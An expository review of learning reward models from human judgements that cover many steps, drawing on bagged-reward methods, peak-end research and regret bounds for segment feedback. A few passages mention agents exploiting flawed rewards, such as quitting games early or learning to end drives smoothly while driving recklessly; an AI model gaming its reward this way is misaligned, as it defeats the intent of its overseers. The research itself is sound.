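# Training reward models when human feedback covers many steps at once

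## Reward models and judgements that cover many steps at once

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives numbers that measure how well it is doing, and adjusts its behaviour to increase their total. At every step the agent is in a state, which is the description of the situation available to it, and takes an action. A self-driving car's state might be its camera images and speed, and its action a small turn of the wheel. A chatbot's state might be the dialogue so far, and its action the next reply. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. The number it receives for a single step is the reward. A full run, from the first state and action to the last, is a trajectory, any unbroken stretch of it is a segment, and the total reward over the run is the return. The goal of training is to find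 a policy with a high average return.

All this assumes that somebody can supply the rewards. In a video game, the score may be enough. In most other settings, an engineer has to write a formula, which is hard to do well. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) develops eight simple sanity checks, applies them to reward formulas from earlier research on self-driving cars, and finds flaws in nearly all of them. Such flaws are harmful because training pushes the agent towards whatever the formula rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards, and others that pursue intermediate rewards and never reach the goal.

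*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) argues that reward functions are hard to design partly because users have only an implicit understanding of what they want. For example, people can often recognise good driving without being able to define it. The paper proposes learning the reward from interaction with the user. People judge samples of the agent's behaviour, and a learning algorithm fits a function, called the reward model, to their judgements. The reward model predicts reward from behaviour, including behaviour that nobody has judged, and the agent trains on these predictions. In practice, fitting the reward model and training the agent usually alternate, because a changed policy produces new behaviour for people to judge.

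Some tasks have no correct answer for a formula to capture. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert compares two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Neither poem is objectively better, but readers can still say which they like. Learning from preferences treats such answers as indirect evidence about a target that nobody can measure. The evidence often consists of choices between two options, which a statistical formula called the Bradley-Terry model can turn into scores. Lambert acknowledges that a reward model reduces a many-sided judgement to a single number, and that the judgement itself may drift while a person works through a long series of examples.

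### Why one judgement often covers many steps

Kaufmann and colleagues think it is usually impractical for a person to score each of an agent's actions, because it takes a lot of effort, the agent has to wait for each answer, and people find it hard to score single actions consistently. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, add that a person evaluating a self-driving car might refuse such a "Sisyphean" task. They also consider a company that uses ratings from users to improve a software interface. Each further request for a rating tries the users' patience, and impatient users may rate the interface lower. If so, asking for finer judgements would take more effort and would also change the opinion the company wants to measure.

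Sometimes the quality of behaviour shows only over a stretch of time. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of rare and difficult traffic situations from the self-driving company Waymo. For a critical moment in each situation, trained raters gave a score from 0 to 10 to each of three ways the car could continue over the next five seconds. They considered safety, legality, reaction time, needless braking and efficiency. Reaction time can only be judged over an interval, because it is the time between a hazard appearing and the car responding. Waymo offers the scores mainly for testing driving models, but at least one team has also used a measure built on them as the reward in training.

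Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, use a similar driving example. An annotator watches the car pass through an intersection, reverse or park, and gives that segment a thumbs up or thumbs down. They expect segments to be easier to evaluate than single actions or whole drives, because the annotator can concentrate on one manoeuvre.

In conversation, a single judgement can cover a longer stretch. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation with Local Implicit Multimodal Feedback* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses recorded conversations that lasted 31 minutes on average. Afterwards, a participant answered a survey question about how positive or negative they had felt overall. This rating is easy to collect and doesn't interrupt the conversation. But the usual methods for training a chatbot on human preferences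 need a judgement after each utterance, and the survey gives only one for the whole conversation.

*Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward* (Tang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes different kinds of feedback by how they group instances into bags. An instance is the smallest unit that somebody could have scored, such as a driving step or an utterance. A bag is a group of instances that receives a single judgement, and the number given to it is the bagged reward. When every bag holds one instance, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward per step. A bag can also hold a segment or the entire trajectory. A drive of 600 steps might thus yield 600 scores, ten scores for segments of 60 steps each, or one score.

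Larger bags of steps give the judge more context and cover more behaviour per judgement, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, but they make it harder to work out which steps account for the score, a problem known as credit assignment. Methods also differ in where they divide a trajectory. Du and colleagues cut it into equal parts, Tang and colleagues let the task determine the boundaries, and *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) includes a setting in which the learning algorithm picks them.

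### Two older fields that learn from bags

Researchers outside reinforcement learning have long worked with bags. In multiple-instance learning, the learner receives groups of instances, called bags, with one label per bag. Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016) give drug discovery as an example in their survey of the field, *Multiple Instance Learning*. A molecule can take many shapes, only some of which may produce the desired effect, and a laboratory can observe the effect of the molecule but not of each shape. Under the standard rule, a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is positive, so with labels of 0 and 1, the bag's label is the maximum of the instance labels. Other problems need a different rule. For example, a traffic jam requires many cars, and a picture of a beach has to contain both sand and water. Carbonneau and colleagues also warn that a model can classify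 bags well but instances poorly. It has to find only one positive instance to label a positive bag correctly, and mistakes about the others don't change the bag's label. A model can also classify instances well but bags poorly. If it wrongly flags 1% of the instances in every negative bag, it is right about 99% of those instances but mislabels every negative bag.

Learning from label proportions uses a different summary of the bag, the share of instances in each class, to predict the labels of individual instances. Yu, Choromanski and colleagues (2014), in *On Learning from Label Proportions*, give as examples the vote shares that governments publish for each area after an election and disease rates by ZIP code. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Label Proportions with Dual-proportion Constraints*, explain that such data is useful because privacy rules can keep individual labels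 out of reach and fine-grained labelling can cost too much. The simplest method adjusts a classifier until its average prediction over each bag matches the known share.

Yu and colleagues proved that a classifier which accurately predicts the share of positives in each bag will also label most individuals correctly, provided that nearly all the members of a typical bag belong to the same class. The guarantee weakens quickly as bags become more mixed. If nine in ten members of every bag share a label, a classifier can match every share exactly and still mislabel a fifth of the individuals, by swapping the labels of the odd one out and one member of the majority. If every bag is exactly half positive, a classifier can be wrong about every individual and still correctly predict 50% for every bag.

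*A Unified Approach to Count-Based Weakly-Supervised Learning* (2023) compares learning from label proportions, where a bag's label is the mean of its instance labels, with multiple instance learning, where it is the maximum. A mean is a sum divided by the size of the bag, so adding up the instance labels is correct by definition in learning from label proportions, and any difficulty comes from how the instances are grouped into bags. When a person judges many steps at once, there is no guarantee that the judgement combines the steps by adding them up.

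### Adding up step scores

Reward models for grouped judgements have mostly assumed that people add. In symbols:

R(B) = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(sₙ, aₙ)

Here B is a bag of n steps, R(B) is the single score the judge gave it, and r(s, a) is the unknown reward for taking action a in state s. The additive assumption is that a bag's score is the unweighted sum of the rewards for its steps.

The formula also assumes that the reward r is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. Whether this restricts the reward depends on what the state includes. For example, a joke is worth less the second time it is told. A Markovian reward can express this if the state holds the whole conversation, but not if it holds only the latest remark. Lee and colleagues include the whole conversation so far in the state, so their reward for an utterance can depend on everything said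 earlier. They then add up the utterance rewards to approximate the final rating.

In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) doubt that human judgement fits the usual version of the formula, which scores each moment independently. A person watches a clip from beginning to end with limited memory, and an early event may affect how they judge a later one. Psychologists have described such biases, including the peak-end rule, in which people give extra weight to the most intense moment and the last one.

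The assumption is very useful in practice because it turns the search for step scores into a set of linear equations. Efroni and colleagues give the general form, with one equation for each trajectory. They count how often the agent took each action in each state and multiply each count by the corresponding unknown reward. The products should add up to the trajectory's score, apart from noise. Least squares then finds the rewards that minimize the sum of the squared differences between these totals and the actual scores.

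A small case shows how much this can recover. Suppose there are three kinds of step, A, B and C, and a judge scores three bags of two steps each:

- A + B = 5
- B + C = 3
- A + C = 4

Adding the three lines gives 2A + 2B + 2C = 12, so A + B + C = 6. Subtracting the first line from this last equation gives C = 1, subtracting the second gives A = 3, and subtracting the third gives B = 2. This recovers every step's score exactly, even though the judge never scored a step on its own. It works because each step appears in two bags, paired with a different step in each.

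Now suppose that A and B always occur together. The judge gives 5 to the bag with A and B, and 6 to the bag with A, B and C. C is still 1, but A = 3 and B = 2 fit no better than A = 5 and B = 0, or A = −10 and B = 15. Even a thousand more bags of the same kind would only make the estimate of A + B more precise, without showing how to divide it between them. The estimator that Efroni and colleagues use still returns a single answer, because it includes a small penalty on large rewards. In this case it would give A and B almost exactly 2.5 each. The even split comes from the penalty, since the judgements don't favour it over any other split with the same sum.

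This is harmless as long as the agent can only do both or neither. But suppose A is signalling, B is changing lanes, and every driver in the clips signalled and then changed lanes. A reward model that gives signalling 2.5 points will reward an agent for signalling and staying in its lane. To settle the split, someone has to judge bags that contain only A or only B. These can come from cutting the clips between A and B or from finding clips that show only one of them.

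A different failure occurs when the judge does not add up the step scores. For example, a judge might score a pair of steps by its better member. If A is a good step worth 1 and B is an indifferent one worth 0, then AA gets 1, AB gets 1, and BB gets 0. Under the additive assumption, the scores for AA and BB imply that A is worth ½ and B is worth 0. AB should then get ½, but the judge gave it 1. No step scores fit all three judgements, and a least-squares fit gives about 0.58 for A and 0.08 for B.

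| Pair | Judge's score | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 1 | 1.17 |
| AB | 1 | 0.67 |
| BB | 0 | 0.17 |

The compromise is wrong about every pair, and one of the errors would change what an agent does. The judge is indifferent between AA and AB, but the fitted model scores AA half a point higher. An agent trained on this model will repeat A whenever doing so reduces its other rewards by less than half a point, though the judge sees no benefit in the repetition. Collecting the same three judgements a thousand times would not change the fit.

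Yet the three scores are enough to determine both values if we know that this judge scores a pair by its better member. The first pair gives A = 1, the last gives B = 0, and the middle one confirms both. In the case of signalling and changing lanes, the problem was too little information, which calls for different bags. Here the problem is the wrong rule for combining rewards, which calls for a different model of the judge. One such model still sums the rewards but makes them non-Markovian, so that the first A in a bag earns 1 and any later A earns nothing. This reproduces all three scores.

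A wrong rule can still fit the judge's scores if they cover too few kinds of bag. If the judge had scored only AA and BB, the additive model would have fitted perfectly with A = ½ and B = 0, and the mistake would have shown only when somebody asked about AB.

Some evaluators in actual research judge a whole bag by a single member. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024), evaluators mark a segment of behaviour as unsafe if the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in it, and further unsafe states don't change the label. The researchers chose this rule because they expected less consistent answers if evaluators counted unsafe states or followed their own impressions. Since they imposed the rule, they could also build it into the model.

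Nobody is in that position with most human ratings. A participant who rates a half-hour conversation follows no stated rule. Waymo's raters have written instructions, which come closer to addition. They start from 10 points and subtract 2 for each fault of safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency, and the deductions add up. But raters deduct points per fault, and a single fault, such as a late reaction, can extend over many steps. Raters may also subtract further points at their discretion when several faults coincide, so two faults can lower the score more when they occur together than when they occur separately.

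## How people turn an episode into one judgement

To learn how people combine moments into one judgement, a researcher needs to know what they thought of each moment and of the whole episode. Pain is convenient for this because people can report how much something hurts while it is happening and then judge the whole episode afterwards.

### The pain experiments

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14 °C for 60 seconds. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds, then continued for another 30 while the water warmed by about one degree. Most students found the extra half-minute less painful but still unpleasant. They expected a third trial, and when the researchers let them choose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long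 one.

Someone who added up the discomfort of each moment would not choose this way, because the long trial contained all the discomfort of the short one plus more. The students' own reports show that the shared part felt about the same in both trials. They used a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14, and after 60 seconds the average rating was 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one.

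The better ending seems to explain why most students chose the long trial. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points during the extra half-minute, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no relief, five did. Kahneman and colleagues suspected that reporting discomfort continuously might draw attention to the worst and last moments, so they repeated the experiment without the dial. The result was similar, with 24 of 37 people choosing the long trial. In the original experiment, 17 of the 32 students correctly said that the long trial had lasted longer, but knowing this had little to do with which trial they chose.

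These results fit the peak-end rule, which in its exact form predicts a judgement close to the average of the most intense moment and the last one. They also illustrate duration neglect, the finding that an episode's length has little effect on how people judge it afterwards.

The rule can reverse the order in which a sum would rank two episodes. Suppose higher scores are better, and each episode has six moments:

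| Moment scores | Sum | Mean of all moments | Mean of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 3 | 8 | 1.33 | 4 |

A judge who adds up the moments prefers the steady episode by 12 to 8, while one who follows the peak-end rule prefers the uneven episode by 4 to 2. Adding a seventh moment worth 1 to the uneven episode raises its sum to 9 but lowers its peak-end score to 3, because the last moment is now worth 1 instead of 3. This is the cold-water result with the signs reversed, since a mildly good ending makes the whole episode seem worse.

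In a 1996 study, Redelmeier and Kahneman looked for the same pattern in hospital patients. They followed 154 people having a colonoscopy and 133 having lithotripsy, which uses shock waves to break up kidney stones. The patients reported their pain during the procedure and later judged the total pain. Their judgements correlated strongly with the worst pain and with the pain of the last three minutes. The colonoscopies lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, but Kahneman and colleagues report that duration had no significant effect on the patients' judgements, either straight afterwards or a month later.

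A correlation like this doesn't show that a better ending causes a better memory. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) tested for causation in *Memories of colonoscopy*, a randomised trial of 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but not very painful. These patients reported less pain in the final minutes than the others (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and afterwards rated the whole procedure less uncomfortable (4.4 against 4.9 out of 10).

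The trial supports the claim about endings, although the effect is modest. It gives less support to the peak-end rule as a full account of how people judge. The patients' average pain correlated with their later rating at 0.56, compared with 0.44 for pain at the worst moment and 0.33 for pain in the final minutes. Pain in the first few minutes had about the same correlation as pain in the last, at 0.32. The length of the procedure correlated at only 0.10, even though longer procedures generally meant more pain in total. Patients had been asked to rate "the total discomfort from the procedure", so a clear request for a total did not get them to add up their pain over time.

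### Peak and end, or a plain average?

Later research has confirmed duration neglect more clearly than the special role of peaks and ends. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 effect sizes from earlier work. Peak and end together correlated with people's overall judgements at 0.58, which would account for about a third of the variation between judgements. Duration had essentially no effect. But the plain average of all the moments predicted those judgements about as well as the peak and end did.

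In some studies, the average was the best predictor of the overall judgement. Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019), in *From Experience to Memory*, showed 40 students a virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes with both happy and violent scenes. The students rated how positive and how aroused they had felt, overall and for each part of the film, and gave the overall ratings again about a week later. The average of the parts predicted the overall rating best in three of four tests. The exception was how positive the film had felt when rated immediately afterwards, which the highest-rated part predicted best. A week later, the average explained 46% of the variation in that rating and the peak-end score 29%. The sample was small, and the students rated the parts from memory, so the study compares two kinds of recollection. Kemp, Burt and Furneaux (2008), in *A test of the peak-end rule with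 extended autobiographical events*, avoided the memory problem by having 49 students send daily text messages about their happiness on holiday. Several ways of summarising the messages predicted the students' later judgements reasonably well, and the peak-end rule did not stand out.

The type of experience probably explains some of the disagreement. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, conclude from earlier studies that the peak-end rule predicts judgements best when an episode is intense, divides into distinct parts, and is judged soon afterwards. They also conclude that duration can matter when something draws attention to it. Mah and Bernstein (2019) found little or no peak-end effect for small, simple pleasures. The two rules are also hard to tell apart, because an episode with a high peak and a good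 ending usually has a high average too.

If every bag has the same number of steps, a reward model that adds up step scores can also fit a judge who averages them. If bags differ in length, it can fit poorly. Suppose a judge gives 8 points to both a five-minute drive and a ten-minute drive of the same quality. An additive model would have to treat each second of the longer drive as worth half as much. Fitting the average instead of the sum solves this problem, but it doesn't help with a judge who follows the peak-end rule, because then the weight of a moment depends on what else happened and on whether anything came after it.

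### Experts who decide from a few cues

*Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards* (Tang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) cites Kahneman and Gary Klein to justify a reward model that can weight moments unequally. Klein is a psychologist who studied how firefighters and other experts make decisions under pressure. In the paper's summary of his work, firefighters, pilots and emergency medical staff concentrate on a few critical cues, recognise a familiar pattern and act quickly.

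This is useful evidence of what experts pay attention to, but much weaker evidence of how they would score an episode, because Klein's experts were deciding what to do next. A fire commander might order a crew out of a building because of one sign that the floor is about to collapse. We can't infer from this how the same commander would rate another crew's handling of the whole fire.

Relying on one cue is also compatible with addition. If a collapsing floor is worth −1,000 and every other consideration is worth 1 or 2, the sum depends almost entirely on the floor. An additive reward model can learn this, as long as the state shows that the floor is about to collapse. Evidence against addition has to show that the same moment counts for more or less depending on the rest of the episode. Klein's studies, at least as Tang and colleagues use them, don't show this, but the cold-water experiment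 does. The first 60 seconds were the same in both trials and seemed less bad when something milder followed.

### Judging somebody else

The main limitation of this research is that most of it concerns people's own pain or pleasure. Someone who rates a self-driving car or a chatbot is judging how well another agent did, and may have felt nothing during the episode comparable to the pain of a colonoscopy.

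A few studies do involve observers. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment by Varey and Kahneman (1992) in which people saw a series of discomfort ratings, supposedly made by someone else every five minutes, and judged the whole episode. The average of the highest and last ratings explained 94% of the variation in their judgements, and adding the episode's length explained only another 3%. People judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be much less unpleasant than 2-5-8. By the sum of the ratings, the longer series would be worse (19 against 15). By the plain average it would be only slightly better (4.75 against 5), while by the mean of peak and end it would be clearly better (6 against 8). In the colonoscopy study, doctors and nurses also judged how much each patient had suffered, without seeing the patient's reports. Their judgements too depended mostly on the worst and final moments, and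 length again made no difference.

So people can show this pattern without having felt the pain themselves. But these observers were still estimating someone's suffering. Li and colleagues studied something closer to rating a performance when they asked 324 patients how much they trusted a physician they had just seen. Trust correlated at 0.86 with patients' ratings of the end of the visit, 0.84 with their ratings of the process and 0.83 with their ratings of its high points. These differences are tiny, and all the answers came from one questionnaire, on which a generally satisfied patient is likely to give high marks throughout.

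Research on robots offers only hints that people follow the peak-end rule. In *Designing nudge agents that promote human altruism* (2021), participants watched a video about robots and said how much of an imaginary 1,000 yen they would give to one of them. Those who saw a version with a positive peak and ending offered 512 yen on average, compared with 409 yen for a version with a negative peak and ending. People who added up the good moments might also give more after the positive version, so the result doesn't show that participants followed the peak-end rule.

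In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), participants gave feedback on a robot's movements and an overall rating. Some of them saw the robot with a broken gripper. They had a lower overall opinion of it, but their feedback on its movements followed much the same pattern as the other participants'. This suggests that an overall rating can reflect something the step-by-step feedback misses, though the comparison was unplanned. Participants also tended to rate the first robot they saw above the second (3.86 against 3.35), so the order of the episodes may affect the score.

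*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) uses 876 corrections by 120 people supervising a robot arm to compare two models of how a supervisor's opinion changes before an interruption. In one model, the opinion falls steadily. In the other, which is based on the peak-end rule, it rises to a peak and then falls. The steady-decline model better predicted when people would interrupt, with an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.11 in one set of tests. This counts against that use of the peak-end rule, but hardly against the rule itself, which is about how people look back on a finished episode. Wang's supervisors were reacting during an episode, and the models did not predict any overall score.

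In a more direct test, researchers would vary the order and number of an agent's steps, and people would score each step and, separately, the whole episode. Varey and Kahneman did roughly this with episodes of discomfort.

### A bias to remove or a preference to keep?

If people's ratings of an agent depart from the sum, the designer of a reward model has to decide how to handle this. Early and colleagues point out that such departures may come from cognitive biases, but may equally reflect rational preferences that depend on something missing from the state.

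Kahneman and colleagues call the choice of the long cold-water trial a mistake. None of the students named an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. On average, they said the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, which was false. The researchers also doubt that anyone would have kept a hand in the water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds. Someone rating a self-driving car would make a similar mistake by forgiving a reckless drive because it ended with smooth parking. An agent trained on such ratings could learn to end drives smoothly while still driving recklessly before that.

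The case for calling it a bias is especially strong when the end of a clip is arbitrary. A researcher who cuts a long drive into one-minute segments decides which moment comes last, and the cut means nothing to the passengers. In the example with six moments, adding one more good step to the clip lowers the uneven episode's score by a point, and it would be odd to treat that drop as something the judge wants.

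Endings can also matter for good reasons. A robot that carries a cup across a room and then drops it has failed, even if it moved more smoothly than a robot that delivered the cup. A rater may also hold that no amount of comfortable driving makes up for nearly hitting a cyclist. This rater remembers the whole drive but doesn't think its moments should trade off against each other, which makes an additive model questionable here. The model can approximate the judgement with a very large penalty for the near miss, but the small rewards from a long enough drive would still outweigh it.

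Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to improve their memory of a medical procedure, but that patients who had been through both a shorter and a longer version would generally choose the longer one again. They write that the question of which preference should count "may not have a straightforward answer".

I think the cold-water experiment suggests a reasonable test, which is whether judges stand by their rating once they see what it implies.

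A rater could score two versions of the same drive, one of which runs longer and adds only mildly bad driving. If the rater scores the longer version higher but withdraws that score after seeing the two side by side, it was probably a mistake. The reward model should keep the preference of a rater who, after such a comparison, still gives the near miss more weight than all the comfortable minutes.

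Changing the question may also help. Back (2025) found that the influence of peaks and ends on people's judgements of their own well-being depended on whether the question was global or more specific.

A designer needs to know how the judge combines moments, whether the aim is to keep the judge's bias or remove it. If the judge follows the peak-end rule but the reward model fits the verdict as a sum of step scores, the bias ends up in those scores, where it is harder to find. The disagreement is about whether to train the agent on the judge's overall verdicts or to infer the scores of the individual moments and train it on their sum.

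## How the number and kind of judgements affect learning speed

Inferring the scores of individual steps requires choosing how many steps each judgement covers (the segment length) and whether the judge gives a number or only a thumbs up or down. Du and colleagues showed mathematically that long segments can slow learning enormously if the judge gives only a thumbs up or down, but that segment length hardly matters if the judge gives numbers. Both results assume that the judge adds up the rewards of the steps in a segment.

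### Totals, thumbs and regret

In their model, an episode is one run of H steps, which they cut into m equal segments of H/m steps. The agent sees every state and action but never the reward for a step, which lies between −r_max and r_max. At the end of each segment it receives one of two kinds of judgement. A total is the sum of the segment's rewards plus random noise. A thumb is either up or down, with a probability that depends on the sum x of the segment's rewards:

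P(thumbs up) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This S-shaped function is the sigmoid. A sum of 0 gives a 50% chance of a thumbs up, a sum of 2 gives 88%, and a sum of −2 gives 12%. Efroni and colleagues had already analysed the case of one total for the whole trajectory (m = 1). Tang and colleagues had experimented with neural reward models for segments but proved no guarantees.

The measure of learning speed is regret, the reward lost during learning compared with always following the best policy. If V* is the average return of the best policy and V_k that of the policy the agent uses in episode k, the regret after K episodes is

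R(K) = (V* − V₁) + (V* − V₂) + … + (V* − V_K)

The main results below have the form R(K) = c√K, where c depends on the problem and the feedback. The average loss per episode is then c/√K, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. Doubling c also quadruples the number of episodes needed to reach a given average loss.

### Learning from thumbs

Du and colleagues first suppose that the agent knows how likely each action is to lead to each next state, which leaves only the rewards to learn. Their algorithm for thumbs, SegBiTS, repeats four steps in every episode:

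1. Fit the rewards. The algorithm finds the reward for each pair of state and action that makes all the thumbs so far most probable, with a small penalty on large rewards. This is maximum likelihood estimation.
2. Add noise. It adds random errors to the fitted rewards. The errors are larger for combinations of rewards that past segments have revealed little about.
3. Plan. It computes the policy with the highest expected return, treating the noisy rewards as if they were true.
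4. Act. It plays one episode with that policy, records the trajectory and the m thumbs, and starts again.

Adding noise to the fitted rewards, an approach called Thompson sampling, makes the agent explore. Suppose a few judgements happen to make overtaking look worse than it is. An agent that trusted the fitted rewards might never overtake again, and so never discover the mistake. With the noise, overtaking occasionally looks attractive, and the agent tries it. The errors in the fitted rewards shrink as judgements accumulate. Thompson sampling also keeps planning easy, because planning with noisy rewards is no harder than planning with true ones. For an agent that doesn't know where its actions lead, a second version adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.

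### The flat ends of the sigmoid

The upper bound on the regret of SegBiTS contains the factor exp(H r_max / 2m), where H r_max / m is the largest sum a segment can have. Du and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid a factor of this kind. With S states and A actions, some environments force every algorithm to a regret of at least the order of

exp((½ − c₀) H r_max / m) · √(SAmK)

where c₀ can be any positive number below ½. Since c₀ can be tiny, the two exponents nearly match.

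The table shows the factor for a 20-step episode with r_max = 1. It also compares a segment in which every step earns 1 with a segment in which one step earns 0 instead.

| Segments (m) | Steps in each | Chance of thumbs down, perfect segment | Chance of thumbs down, one step worth 0 | exp(H r_max / 2m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 in a billion | 6 in a billion | 22,000 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 7.4 |
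| 10 | 2 | 12% | 27% | 2.7 |
| 20 | 1 | 27% | 50% | 1.6 |

A judge of whole episodes would almost always give a thumbs up, with or without the flaw, because the sums are 20 and 19 and the sigmoid is nearly flat at those values. The agent would need hundreds of millions of episodes to detect the difference. When the judge rates single steps, the sums are 1 and 0, where the sigmoid is steep, and a few dozen judgements are enough to suggest which is better. Going from five segments to one multiplies the factor by about 3,000, and therefore the number of episodes needed by about nine million, if nothing else changes.

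These figures describe the worst case over very long runs. In this example with m = 1, the lower bound applies only after tens of millions of episodes. The bound also relies on environments in which the good policy earns the maximum reward at every step and the bad ones earn slightly less. If an agent behaves well at some steps and badly at others, its rewards roughly cancel out, and the sum of even a long segment falls on the steep part of the curve. The problem is most severe for an agent that is already good, such as a car that drives well nearly all the time and gets a thumbs up for every long clip.

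The lower bound also contains √m, which pulls the other way. Each thumb is partly a coin toss, and cutting an episode more finely adds more tosses. A standard statistical calculation shows both effects. Suppose the agent repeats the same episode N times and every segment has the sum x. For large N, the best estimate of the episode's total has a typical error of about

√( m (e^x + e^(−x) + 2) / N )

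If each of the 20 steps earns 1, each segment's sum is x = 20/m, and the error is 16.8/√N with five segments, 9.8/√N with ten and 10.1/√N with twenty. Going from ten segments to twenty therefore doubles the judge's work and slightly increases the error. If every step earns 0, the error is 2√m/√N, so a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down for the whole episode is best. Shorter segments help when longer ones would push the sums onto the flat ends of the curve, but they are not always better, even if the judge follows the assumed rule exactly.

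### Why totals are different

Efroni and colleagues showed that if the agent knows where its actions lead, learning from total scores, which involve no flattening curve, is a linear bandit problem. In this well-studied problem, a learner repeatedly chooses between options whose average payoffs are unknown but follow a linear formula. Here, each option is a policy, represented by the expected number of times it takes each action in each state. Its average payoff follows the paper's formula for a trajectory's score, with these expected counts in place of the actual counts.

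Optimism is a common method for such problems. The agent picks the policy with the highest estimated return plus a bonus for uncertainty, so it either does well or learns something. Efroni and colleagues proved that its regret is at most about SAH√K. But finding the most optimistic policy is computationally hard in general, so they also used Thompson sampling, which is practical but has a weaker regret bound of (SA)^(3/2) H√K.

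Du and colleagues improved the optimistic method by adding an opening phase. Their algorithm, E-LinUCB, first computes a mixture of policies that measures the least certain combination of rewards as accurately as possible, which statisticians call an E-optimal experimental design, and plays it for a while. In the earlier example of signalling and changing lanes, this phase would include enough episodes with only one of the two to tell their rewards apart. This requires assuming that some mixture of policies can separate all the rewards. After the opening phase, the algorithm fits the rewards by least squares and chooses policies optimistically.

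The main term of the algorithm's regret bound is SA√(HK), which is smaller than the earlier bound by a factor of √H, or ten for an episode of 100 steps. The number of segments appears only inside a logarithm. The opening phase adds a term that doesn't grow with K but grows with H⁵, so the improvement may show only in long runs.

Extra segments help so little because of how the noise adds up. In this model, each step contributes independent noise with a variance of at most about 1, so a single total for 20 steps has a noise variance of at most about 20. If the 20 steps are split into five segments of four, each segment's total has a variance of at most about 4, and the sum of the five totals has the same variance as the single total. Splitting the total into parts therefore doesn't improve an agent's estimate of what the whole episode is worth.

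Totals for smaller parts of an episode can still help to separate its steps, which might speed up learning within the gap between the two regret bounds of Du and colleagues. They proved that no algorithm can have a regret below the order of √(SAHK), which is smaller than their upper bound by a factor of √(SA). With three states and five actions, that factor is about 4.

Liu, Wang and colleagues closed the gap for problems with very many states in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*. Their agent describes each state-action pair by d known features, such as speed or distance to the next car, and learns one weight per feature instead of a separate reward for every pair. The table gives the bounds for agents that know where their actions lead, leaving out logarithms and smaller terms.

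| | Separate reward for each pair | Rewards built from d features |
|---|---|---|
| Totals, upper bound | SA√(HK) | d√(HK) |
| Totals, lower bound | √(SAHK) | d√(HK) |
| Thumbs, exponential factor in the upper bound | exp(H r_max / 2m) | exp(H r_max / 2m) |
| Thumbs, lower bound | exp((½ − c₀) H r_max / m) √(SAmK) | exp(H r_max / 2m) d√(mK) |

With features, the upper and lower bounds for totals agree, and neither depends on m. Agents take longer to learn when they also have to find out where their actions lead, but the difference between totals and thumbs remains.

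### What the simulations test

Du and colleagues tested SegBiTS in an artificial environment with nine states, five actions and episodes of 100 steps. They varied the number of segments from 1 to 100 and ran each setting 20 times, with 30,000 episodes per run. Regret fell rapidly as the number of segments rose. This result supports the direction of the effect but can't confirm its full size, because the exponential factor grows from 3.5 with 20 segments to about 72 billion with one, while regret in this environment could not exceed three million per run.

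The experiments with totals used only three states and 1,000 episodes because E-LinUCB takes a lot of computation. Regret stayed almost the same when there were few segments and fell slightly when there were many.

Liu and colleagues found the same contrast with 30 states, six actions and episodes of 24 steps. Their rewards were so small (r_max = 0.1) that the exponential factor fell only from 3.3 with one segment to 1.05 with 24. Other terms in the bound also depend on m and may account for part of the improvement with thumbs.

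In all these experiments, a simulated judge gave feedback by exactly the rule the algorithms assume. The results show that the algorithms behave roughly as the theory predicts when its assumptions hold.

### Where to cut an episode

Equal segments are convenient but can be awkward to judge, as when a driving clip ends halfway through an intersection. Liu and colleagues asked whether an algorithm could learn faster from thumbs-up and thumbs-down judgements if it chose the segment boundaries itself. Their algorithm sees the complete trajectory and decides how many segments to make and where to divide them before it receives any judgements.

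In the resulting bound, a segment of ℓ steps contributes a cost of

e^(ℓ r_max) + 2 + e^(−ℓ r_max)

and the regret depends on the square root of the sum of these costs. Because the cost rises ever more steeply with length, equal segments give the smallest sum for any fixed number of segments. Take 20 steps with r_max = 1. Five segments of four steps cost about 283 in total. One segment of 12 steps and four of two steps cost about 163,000, nearly all of it from the long one. The square roots are about 17 and 400. What happens in the segments affects the bound only through logarithms, so choosing boundaries by content brings no substantial gain.

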